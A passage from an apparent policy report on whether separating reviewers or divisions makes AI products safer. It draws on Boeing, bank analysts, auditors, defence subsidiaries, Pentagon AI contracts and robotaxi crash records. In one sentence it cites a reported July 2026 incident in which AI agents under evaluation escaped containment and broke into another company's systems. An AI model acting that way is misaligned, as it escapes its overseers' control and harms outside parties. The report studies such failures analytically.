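The panel also looked at Boeing's executive pay, in which product safety made up about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022. The long-term bonus scheme required executives to complete a safety training course that year. Microsoft has also tied part of its leaders' pay to security. But if safety makes up only 4% of a bonus, as at Boeing, an executive could do badly on safety and still collect nearly the whole bonus.

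In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of its review panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). A year later, it proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations that occurred between September 2023 and February 2024, while the panel was still working. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a Boeing employee outside Boeing's ODA unit had pressed one of the unit's members to sign off a 737 MAX "so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule", although the member had already found that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

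The member reached an honest conclusion about the aircraft, so the unit was doing part of its job. But the pressure was the same kind that representatives had reported in 2016. The FAA said it had used its full legal authority to impose penalties, but the fines equaled roughly an hour and a half of Boeing's gross profit at its 2018 peak.

The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. In 2019 it took back the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each 737 MAX, but in late September 2025 the two began issuing these certificates in alternate weeks. Penhallow could copy this arrangement if it had an outside reviewer with limited staff. The reviewer would examine a proportion of releases in full, and could compare its refusal rate with that of Penhallow's own board.

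### Does separating the money help?

Boeing's reforms mostly changed reporting lines and left the pay with Boeing. American banks and British accounting firms have also separated some of the money.

During the technology boom of the late 1990s, investment banks employed analysts to tell investors which shares to buy. The same banks earned large fees from the companies that issued those shares. Some analysts publicly recommended shares they privately thought were terrible. In April 2003, ten banks settled with US regulators, agreeing to pay about $1.4 billion and to separate research from investment banking. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay or budgets, or decide which companies they covered. Analysts could no longer help win banking business, and a compliance officer had to supervise many of their conversations with bankers.

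Kadan and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, compared analysts' recommendations before and after the settlement and related rules. Afterwards, analysts made fewer optimistic recommendations, and the ones they made were more informative to investors. Analysts were also no longer more likely to be optimistic about companies that had a banking relationship with their employer. This is probably the best evidence that separating reviewers from financial incentives can change what they say.

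After the settlement, analysts with a banking relationship to a company were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations about it. Negative and neutral recommendations became more common but less informative to investors, and recommendations as a whole also became less informative. The study can't isolate the effect of the settlement because many banks switched from a five-step rating scale to a three-step one at about the same time, the boom had collapsed, and other new rules applied to analysts at every firm.

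The settlement did not completely remove the shared incentive, because banks could still base analysts' pay on the whole firm's results. In 2010 a judge loosened some of the terms but refused to let bankers and analysts discuss market conditions without a chaperone. In 2015 the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, wrote many of the same protections into a rule for all its members. As a result, much of the separation no longer depends on the settlement.

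British regulators tried something similar with auditors, who check companies' accounts. The Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) earn much of their money from consulting. After several corporate collapses, critics worried that the firms cared more about consulting than about challenging their audit clients. In 2020 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, asked the four firms to run their audit practices separately by June 2024, although each would remain one firm.

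Each audit practice now has its own profit and loss account. It also has a board, with a majority of independent members, whose job is to put audit quality first. The profits a firm distributes to its audit partners should not persistently exceed what the audit practice earns, so consulting cannot keep subsidising them. Audit partners' pay should depend above all on the quality of their audits.

Audit quality has improved, but separation may not be the reason. In 2019–20, about two-thirds of the audits that the FRC inspected at the largest firms needed no more than limited improvements. By 2022–23, the proportion was about three-quarters. Much of that rise came while the firms were still putting separation in place and were also facing large fines and close scrutiny for earlier failures. The FRC also does not choose audits at random, so figures for different years are not strictly comparable.

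| Who checks | What the reforms separated | What the checkers still share |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's certification unit | Reporting lines, at least on paper | Salary, career and furlough ranking at Boeing |
| Bank analysts | Pay and budgets from investment banking | The results of the whole bank |
| Big Four auditors | Audit profits from consulting profits | One firm, and fees from the companies they audit |

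The auditors' remaining conflict would be hard to remove because the company being audited still pays them. Penhallow would have the same problem if it hired an outside firm to approve the dosing aid. Even if the firm's staff owned no Penhallow shares, they would know that they could lose next year's contract by refusing approval. If all AI developers had to pay into a fund and someone else chose the reviewer, that would address the conflict better than separating teams inside the company.

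### Drift without greed

The reviewer in the worked example knows the risk and approves the release because doing so is in the reviewer's interest. Sociologists call such a person an amoral calculator, and some think amoral calculators cause fewer disasters than people suppose. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) contrast the amoral calculator with sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

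Before the disaster, engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the shuttle came home safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. The people who approved the last launch sincerely believed it was safe. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually becomes normal.

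Suppose Penhallow's medical board requires tests on 500 patients with kidney disease before each release. One spring the hospitals can supply only 430, and the board makes an exception. Nobody reports any harm, so the next team asks for an exception at 400 and gets it more easily. After three years the board routinely accepts 250 and regards anyone who asks for 500 as difficult. This could happen even if all the board's members were on flat salaries.

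Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this kind of drift. Under pressure to deliver, people who want to wait have to prove that there is a danger. Past success gives false assurance. The division of labour keeps warnings from reaching the people who could act on them, and outside overseers become too friendly with the companies they oversee. Since pressure to deliver usually comes from money, this explanation overlaps with the one about incentives, but the two call for different remedies. Taking away the reviewers' shares would help if reviewers are weighing their own financial gain, but it would do little to restore a standard that everyone has honestly forgotten.

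The Boeing evidence fits both explanations. The employee who wanted a signature in time for a delivery was responding to the schedule. The representatives who kept quiet about the ten-second test may well have thought they had done everything the rules required. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure discovered that FAA staff had drafted a review of MCAS after the first crash and found that Boeing had complied with the regulations. A reviewer with no financial interest could also have approved the aircraft if they had checked only for compliance.

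### How far the accidents resemble AI

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four causes are present in AI companies. Developers compete hard, treat uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and separate safety staff from the people who decide on launches. They also write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies, which the paper likens to Boeing certifying its own aircraft. But Boeing had more outside oversight than AI developers do, because its representatives applied standards that the FAA had set, and the FAA could take the work back.

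The comparison also has weaknesses. The paper draws on *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX, all of which ended badly. It acknowledges that such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. A fair test would also count organisations that drifted and recovered, as the Navy's submarine programme did in the 1980s. Those are much harder to find because there is no accident inquiry to document them.

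Warning signs are also harder to recognise in AI than in rocketry. An engineer can remove a rocket seal and measure its wear, but people often disagree about whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. Barkett and colleagues think this makes drift more dangerous, because people can't correct drift they don't notice. It also makes drift harder to prove, since proof requires an agreed standard from which the company departed.

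AI developers do know more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, and many of their employees warn about them in public. The paper acknowledges this but expresses doubt that awareness helps much if the organisation stays the same. Boeing's experience partly supports this doubt. Its managers knew from their own 2016 survey that many representatives felt pressure, and seven years later an employee was still pressing for a signature.

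There is little direct evidence from AI companies. Safety researchers have resigned and complained that products came first, and developers have rewritten their safety policies. As Barkett and colleagues say, this could mean that standards are slipping or that companies are learning, and "consistency is not proof". They also cite OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their containment and broke into another company's systems. This was a serious safeguard failure, but showing that it came from normalised deviance would require evidence that staff had seen smaller escapes earlier and got used to them.

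Several of the paper's recommendations would work against both greed and drift. Under them, people outside the chain of command that wants to ship could stop a release, and someone other than the developer would fund outside evaluators. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing. Each new stage of a release would need fresh evidence of safety, however good the record so far. Penhallow's board would then have to explain in writing why 430 patients were enough, and the next team could not simply cite the exception.

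Barkett and colleagues also suggest a way to tell drift from learning. Changes to a company's safety policies should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, and competitors' launches if its standards are slipping. Outsiders can already try this test on AI developers' published policies, and Penhallow could try it on its own medical board's records. If the exceptions for kidney patients cluster in the weeks after a rival releases a dosing aid, the board has a problem regardless of who pays its members.

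## What separate defence and government divisions achieve

Penhallow could move its ministry tool into a defence division with its own staff and directors and a locked building. Arms makers and technology companies already run divisions like this. Their experience helps show whether separation makes the work safer or mainly helps a company sell to a demanding customer.

For a defence product, assurance can mean three things. Secrecy means nobody without permission can read the ministry's data or tamper with the system. Reliability means the tool flags the right buildings. Limits on use mean the ministry cannot use the tool for purposes the law or Penhallow has ruled out, such as picking targets with no human involved. A company can provide one of these without the others. A tool on a sealed network could be completely secure and still misidentify a school as an ammunition store, and an agency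 could use a very accurate tool to follow journalists.

### Owners who may not look inside

The United States probably has the strictest form of separation within one group of companies. Foreign firms own many US defence contractors. The Pentagon lets these contractors do classified work only if the owner gives up a good deal of control, to keep the owner from reading classified files or disrupting secret projects. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, approves each arrangement. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* compares the options for foreign-controlled companies.

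| | Special security agreement | Proxy agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Three outside directors, one or two company officers with security clearance, and one or two directors who represent the owner | Three proxy holders, who elect any other directors |
| What the owner decides | The owner keeps its ownership rights, but the outside directors monitor its decisions | Only major matters, such as a merger, a bankruptcy or the sale of the company's assets |
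| The owner's visits | Routine business visits, with notice | No routine business visits |
| Secret work | The most sensitive material may require a finding that access will not harm national security | No extra restrictions |

A proxy agreement makes the subsidiary almost a separate company. The proxy holders are US citizens with no previous connection to the subsidiary or its owner, and they cast the owner's votes as they see fit. The subsidiary must also have the structure and finances to survive on its own.

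*The Corporate Governance of National Security* (Verstein, 2018) reports that about 400 companies had government-approved directors, including the US operations of Rolls-Royce, BAE and Siemens. The agreements purport to replace a director's normal duties to shareholders with a duty to the US national interest. An owner needs the agency's consent to dismiss one of these directors, and a former senior official knew of no dismissals in five years. A proxy holder's pay cannot change during the appointment, and even a social meeting with the owner requires a written report. If the owner has a seat on the board, it must go to someone without a security clearance, because that director must not see any secrets.

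These rules provide much of what Caputo wanted for safety advisers at AI companies, including secure jobs and pay that does not depend on the company's growth. If Penhallow had to accept a proxy agreement, three outsiders would run its defence business, and they could refuse to tell its chief executive what the ministry was doing with the tool.

Separation this strict is expensive. One director told Verstein that his $2 billion company had spent $30 million to make sure one unclassified contract did not undermine its classified ones.

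### What official reviews found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reviewed these arrangements several times. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) examined 14 contractors with foreign owners and found that most of the approved directors only attended four meetings a year and made sure that the company had security policies, without checking whether anyone followed them. Most relied on company security officers to monitor the owner's visits, but these officers generally knew little about the business or its defence programmes.

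Some of the directors also had conflicts of interest. At two companies under proxy agreements, which had removed the owner's votes, a proxy holder was also the chief executive. These proxy holders received up to $50,000 a year to protect the Pentagon's interests and more than $100,000 a year to serve the company, so they still shared incentives with the owner.

The companies also had far more contact with their owners than one would expect under a proxy arrangement. One proxy company approved 322 requests for contact in a year, 94 of which covered repeated contacts over three months. A company with a special security agreement had 236 visits in a year, lasting about a week on average. Reports on these visits usually named the people and the programme but left out what they discussed.

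Much of this contact had an ordinary business purpose. One contractor sold and serviced its owner's equipment, so its technicians needed parts and advice from the owner almost constantly. Penhallow's defence division would need similar help whenever the base model changed or behaved oddly.

Special security agreements were weaker still. Companies that had them were not supposed to work with the most highly classified information, but 12 of the 33 had exceptions, which covered at least 47 contracts. The owners of two companies used export licences to obtain unclassified technology that the companies did not want to share. One of these companies later had to compete against its own technology for a US Army contract.

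GAO did not determine whether any owner had obtained secrets. The Pentagon agreed that some directors should do more, but disputed the finding that most of them did little. Six years earlier, officials had told GAO (1990) that they knew of no leaks under special security agreements, although most of those interviewed thought the policy was inadequate.

The absence of known leaks offers little reassurance. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) reported that the agency in charge did not know how many contractors were operating under protective measures. One foreign-owned contractor appeared to have had access to classified information for at least six months before any such measure was in place. The Pentagon replied that its process was adequate but gave GAO no evidence.

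Inspection results are also inconclusive. Verstein found that about 19% of companies under foreign influence earned a "commendable" rating in 2014, compared with 17% of defence contractors' facilities in general in 2012. But in a 2011 report, 1.7% of companies under foreign influence had low ratings, compared with 0.7% of the rest. The differences are small, and officials watch foreign-owned companies more closely, so any good results may be due more to this oversight than to the boards.

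More recent figures are no more helpful on this point. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) counted 815 security violations in the 2025 fiscal year, but across all contractors with clearance, whoever owns them. In August 2025 the Senate Banking Committee (2025) wrote to GAO requesting a new review of the safeguards against foreign influence. Meanwhile, in May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending those safeguards to many contractors on unclassified work, who would have to disclose foreign ownership and, where necessary, limit its influence, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026).

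A finding from a 1993 survey of foreign-owned contractors would be useful to Penhallow. The two defence agencies that ran the survey concluded that the approved directors did better when they checked the security controls themselves than when they relied on the company's managers. The directors' own checks seem to have mattered at least as much as the wording of the agreement.

All these reviews were about secrets and foreign control. They did not cover whether a contractor under a proxy agreement builds a more reliable radar than one without, so there is hardly any evidence on whether the strictest separation available improves the kind of safety that Penhallow's dosing team worries about.

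### A subsidiary built around its customers

Google created a government subsidiary in June 2022 for commercial reasons. Kurian (2022), who ran Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and software, said in *Introducing Google Public Sector* that the subsidiary would help federal, state and local governments and educational institutions modernise their technology. It would have its own chief executive and board.

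A proxy board exists to keep the owner out of a subsidiary's affairs, whereas Google's board was to be a "feedback channel" that would help the subsidiary meet its customers' needs and stand out in the market. The subsidiary would have its own sales, customer support, compliance and security operations staff, but it would sell Google Cloud's existing products. Its customers would include city governments and schools as well as the armed forces.

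More than 100 Google products also had authorisation at the moderate or high level of FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses cloud services, before the subsidiary existed. Google therefore did not need a separate company to satisfy the government's assessors. The subsidiary may well have made later approvals easier, since it could employ people who knew the rules. The founding announcement was partly an advertisement, so Google may have separated the work more strictly than it told the public.

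Kurian added that the subsidiary would follow Google's "existing principles". At the time, Google's AI principles ruled out building weapons. Google dropped that pledge in February 2025, and a subsidiary that follows its parent's principles has to follow such changes too. Later that year, Google Public Sector won a Pentagon contract for AI.

### Escorts who could not read the code

Microsoft's government cloud had a boundary that looked stricter. The Pentagon requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident, but Microsoft relies on engineers around the world. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Pentagon officials had suggested hiring Americans to maintain the system. Indy Crowley, who represented Microsoft in the talks, said the extra labour would have made the cloud too expensive for the government.

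Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States with security clearances to work with engineers in China. An engineer would file a request to work on the government's system, and an escort would pick it up. The two met on a video call, where the engineer sent commands and the escort pasted them into the system. This arrangement lasted nearly a decade and covered the most sensitive data below the classified level, including material that directly supported military operations.

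The escorts often could not tell what they were pasting. In January 2025, a Microsoft contractor advertised for escorts at a starting wage of $18 an hour, with a security clearance required but technical skills only preferred. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, told ProPublica that if a script with a harmless name did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". He also thought there was a limit to how many systems an engineer could disrupt this way.

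The American government had already faced this problem during the Second World War, when it took over General Dyestuff, a chemical company, and removed an executive, Ernst Halbach, because it had decided he was a front for the enemy. According to Verstein, the company then floundered under managers who did not know the business. The government brought Halbach back as a consultant, and he was soon earning more than the chief executive. In both cases, the people the government trusted still needed the expertise of the people it distrusted.

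Penhallow could easily make the same mistake. If its defence division hired mainly for security clearances, its staff would have to ask the chatbot engineers to fix anything serious, and would be unable to judge the fixes they installed.

Microsoft defended the arrangement, saying that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that it trained the escorts, and that it had an internal process for reviewing requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the idea, said that activity logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. ProPublica acknowledged that it was hard to know whether any escorted engineer had ever attacked the government.

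Microsoft also said that it had told the government about the escorts. In August 2025, ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan Microsoft had submitted that February. The plan mentioned escorts for "non-screened personnel" but not China or foreign engineers. Outside assessors are supposed to check such plans, but the company being assessed hires and pays them. One former Microsoft employee said of its assessor, Kratos, "You're paying for the outcome you want." Kratos strongly denied this, and Microsoft said it had followed the government's process. British auditors have the same conflict of interest.

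After the story came out, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud in July 2025. The next month, the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern, opened an investigation and ordered an outside audit, according to ProPublica. In September, new Pentagon rules barred people from adversarial countries from working on its cloud systems. ProPublica reported that escorts now had to be "technically qualified" in the systems they gave access to, and that companies had to keep detailed logs of each session. In December, President Trump signed a law that bars anyone based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from direct or indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud systems. The Pentagon did not tell ProPublica the results of its investigation or the audit.

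The ban addresses spying, but not the risk that an honest engineer in Texas sends a faulty command to an escort who cannot spot the fault. Requiring qualified escorts helps with both problems. Federal guidelines for maintenance inside government offices had already called for escorts with technical qualifications.

### The Pentagon's AI contracts

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The news site The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis for tools the military now uses on its classified networks.

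All four contracts provide for the company and the military to share information with each other. This could make the tools more reliable, because engineers need to hear about faults to fix them. But it also means the developers work closely with the customer, which makes it harder for them to judge the customer's requests with detachment. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department.

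Two of the companies had announced government products that June. Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. It said these models understood intelligence documents better than its ordinary ones, refused fewer requests involving classified material, and had gone through the same safety tests as its other models. OpenAI brought its work for public agencies into one programme, OpenAI for Government, and offered some agencies custom models for national security. It said every use had to comply with its usage policies.

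Claude Gov is a product line and OpenAI for Government is a way of organising sales and support, so neither resembles a proxy company. Each government product also draws on its company's general models. The companies usefully adapted the products to the customer's work and secrecy rules, but in its announcement Anthropic promised only the same safety testing as for its consumer models. A hospital buying Penhallow's dosing aid would want more assurance than a promise that the aid had passed the same tests as the chatbot.

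### The disputed clause on refusals

Developers train consumer chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. A bomb disposal expert may need to make the same request, and in that setting a refusal is a fault. A government version of a model could therefore reasonably refuse less often.

The Pentagon seems to have wanted OpenAI's models to refuse very few requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in an updated version of OpenAI's contract that sought "minimal refusal rates". Another document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded contract with the same version number as the updated version.

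OpenAI and the Pentagon deny ever agreeing to the clause. OpenAI says the document was an earlier Pentagon draft, and that it rejected the wording and the Pentagon removed it before signing. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the clause had been signed. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

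Both accounts could be mostly true if the draft and the signed contract had the same version number but different wording. The government could settle the matter by releasing the signed text. The evidence so far supports the claim that the Pentagon asked for the clause, but not that OpenAI accepted it.

The request matters even if OpenAI turned it down. "Minimal" does not distinguish between refusals that get in an analyst's way and refusals that protect someone. Penhallow's tool might decline to identify a building because the sensor data is too poor, and such a refusal makes the tool more reliable. If its contract rewarded the division for a low refusal rate, the engineers would have a reason to make the tool guess. This is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, since the customer can count refusals far more easily than wrong answers.

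### Who sets the limits

A developer can limit what a government does with its model by writing limits into the contract, training the model to refuse certain requests, or keeping its own staff and monitoring software involved after delivery. Classified work makes monitoring difficult, because most of the developer's employees may not see what the customer types. Penhallow could ban a purpose in its contract with the ministry and never find out that an analyst had used the tool for it.

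OpenAI described a mix of these methods when it announced an agreement for classified networks at the end of February 2026. The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it would keep control of its safety software, run the models only in the cloud, and involve engineers with security clearances. This gives the company more than a written promise, provided that those engineers can raise objections with someone who has the power to act on them.

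Anthropic's experience is a better test of whether a company-wide policy binds a government product. Even before Anthropic's dispute with the government, the policy did not apply to every customer in the same way. In 2024 Anthropic said it had made contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use its models for purposes such as lawful foreign intelligence analysis, while its bans on designing weapons and on some other uses stayed in place. The government product therefore had its own version of the rules, but the parent company decided how much they could differ.

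In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, based the weapons limit partly on his view that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that act without a human. The Pentagon held that the law and the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses what it buys.

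Neither side gave way, and at the end of February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. Both rulings were interim. They concerned how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, and did not give suppliers a general right to restrict military use.

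Anthropic held its government product to its policy, losing the customer rather than dropping the two limits. But the policy could not stop the Pentagon from turning to OpenAI and others. A company-wide rule against autonomous targeting would matter only if Penhallow were prepared to lose the ministry's contract. Penhallow could keep such a rule more easily if the defence division brought in 5% of its income rather than 60%.

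In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), the academics Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg explain the dispute by how each company is structured. They argue that Anthropic, with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, exists mainly to pursue safe AI, so it cannot easily justify a controversial contract by the money it brings in. OpenAI's non-profit parent can spend its share of the profits on causes such as disease research, which lets OpenAI present a Pentagon contract as a way of paying for good works.

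Ownership probably affected how each company saw its choices, but two companies are too few to test the theory. Anthropic's structure did not keep it out of defence work, since it signed the same kind of contract as OpenAI in 2025 and built special models for intelligence agencies. Its leaders might have held to the same two limits under a different structure. At both companies, the chief executive took a leading part in the negotiations over military use, and the government product teams do not seem to have had an independent say.

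## Driverless cars: separate companies and consumer products compared

Defence divisions publish almost nothing about how often their products fail, but companies that run automated cars on American roads must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. These companies also organised the work differently from one another, so driving is the closest any use of AI comes to a test of whether separation makes a product safer.

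Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and later became a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Cruise had its own chief executive, but General Motors (GM) owned about 80% of it. Uber developed driverless cars in its Advanced Technologies Group, a division separate from its ride-hailing app. Tesla develops driving software inside the business that sells cars to the public, and its robotaxis run a modified version of the software its customers use.

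### Uber's division had no safety plan

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by software struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

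TTNews reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise pedestrians outside marked crossings and did not let it brake automatically just before a collision. The operator was therefore the only safeguard. Other companies put a second person in the car.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber's division had assessed safety risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failings to an "inadequate safety culture". The division had no safety department of its own, no formal safety plan, no standard operating procedures and no manager responsible for preventing accidents.

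Uber had received plenty of warnings. Harris's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving the company's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Most were minor, but one car hit a bollard in a bicycle lane, and another hit a parked car after its operator took over to avoid a head-on collision.

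Uber had separated the work from its consumer app without separating the checking from the building.

The NTSB partly blamed insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department, and told NHTSA's acting head that companies testing automated vehicles on public roads needed safety risk management requirements. Uber promised in August 2020 to publish more safety information, according to Laing's *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (2020). That December it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer of driverless vehicles.

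### Cruise and the frozen video

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. Fortune (2024) reported that the software misclassified the impact as a side collision and began to pull over without detecting that the woman was underneath the car. The car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

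Before the end of the month, regulators alleged that Cruise had withheld important details, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permit. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*).

Cruise staff had tried to show officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, but a bad internet connection repeatedly froze it. According to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), the staff then said nothing about the part that officials probably could not see. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting false reports that their car had caused the accident.

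The lawyers found that nobody had intentionally deceived the regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). They blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated processes, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. EV inFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry* quotes their description of the suspension as a "self-inflicted wound" by senior people who seemed not to understand how a regulated business should treat its regulators. Cruise paid for the inquiry, so the finding about intent deserves some caution, although the lawyers did criticise the leadership. Nine senior figures left, including the chief executive, and Cruise cut 24% of its staff, Carscoops reported.

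Separating a subsidiary from its parent's commercial habits can also cut it off from the parent's experience. GM had dealt with safety regulators for decades. If Cruise had worked more closely with GM, someone might have told the engineers to stop the meeting and describe the dragging aloud. That is speculation, since the lawyers attributed the failure to Cruise and did not compare corporate structures.

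In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM combined Cruise's engineers with its own to concentrate on driver assistance for the cars it sells, moving from an arrangement like Waymo's to one like Tesla's.

Cruise's poor reputation is based on one accident and its aftermath, because outsiders cannot calculate its crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It found 50 crashes involving Cruise cars that were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. But IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives no rate for Cruise, because only Waymo had supplied its driverless mileage.

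### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. That works out to about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected from human drivers.

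For its own cars, Waymo counts the crashes it reported to NHTSA, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, excluding freeways. Human drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes.

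Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars, a reduction of 82%. The human rate includes an allowance for unreported crashes. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6, and the reduction would still be about 74%.

The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. Waymo's cars also had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. Waymo does not assign fault, so the 88 include any in which another driver hit a stopped Waymo.

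Some of the remaining differences could favour Waymo. The human drivers include people who were drunk or half asleep, so the comparison does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also could not adjust for the time of day. Its cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but crashes that set off an airbag, which can happen even in an empty car, also fell by 82%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

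The IIHS study is a useful check on Waymo's own figures. Its researchers read the crash reports, removed duplicates and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study's injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, though the researchers depended on Waymo for the mileage.

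### The roads left out of the comparison

On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, saying they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" there. The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a video showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo responded by pausing freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that it had offered them in five of its operating areas.

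This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. The company said no collisions or injuries had resulted (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026), and its cars continued to serve city streets. By the end of November, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

The suspension doesn't contradict the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. Its cars can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still handle freeway roadworks badly. Hospitals should also be wary of assuming that a dosing aid with a good record on insulin will be safe with chemotherapy.

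Waymo has a formal process for approving releases, which tests each new combination of software and hardware against set criteria. It also has the process itself examined through a safety case. The cars that drove into construction zones had presumably passed this process. Waymo's separation from Google's consumer products did not prevent these incidents, and an outside regulator had to impose the restriction.

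### Tesla's customers as safety drivers

Tesla's main driving product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, requires a person behind the wheel who watches the road and can take over at any moment. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they drive without human supervision under certain conditions.

Tesla had 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions in mid-2026, 56% more than a year earlier. Its chief executive's pay award is tied to subscriptions and to vehicles delivered, including robotaxis in commercial operation. Neither measure includes crashes, so the pressure from shared incentives extends to the chief executive.

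*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that federal records list 236 crashes in July 2026 with Tesla's driver assistance in use, four of them fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) later identified further deaths, but redactions in the records limit what the public can learn about them. A record that the system was on does not establish that it caused the crash.

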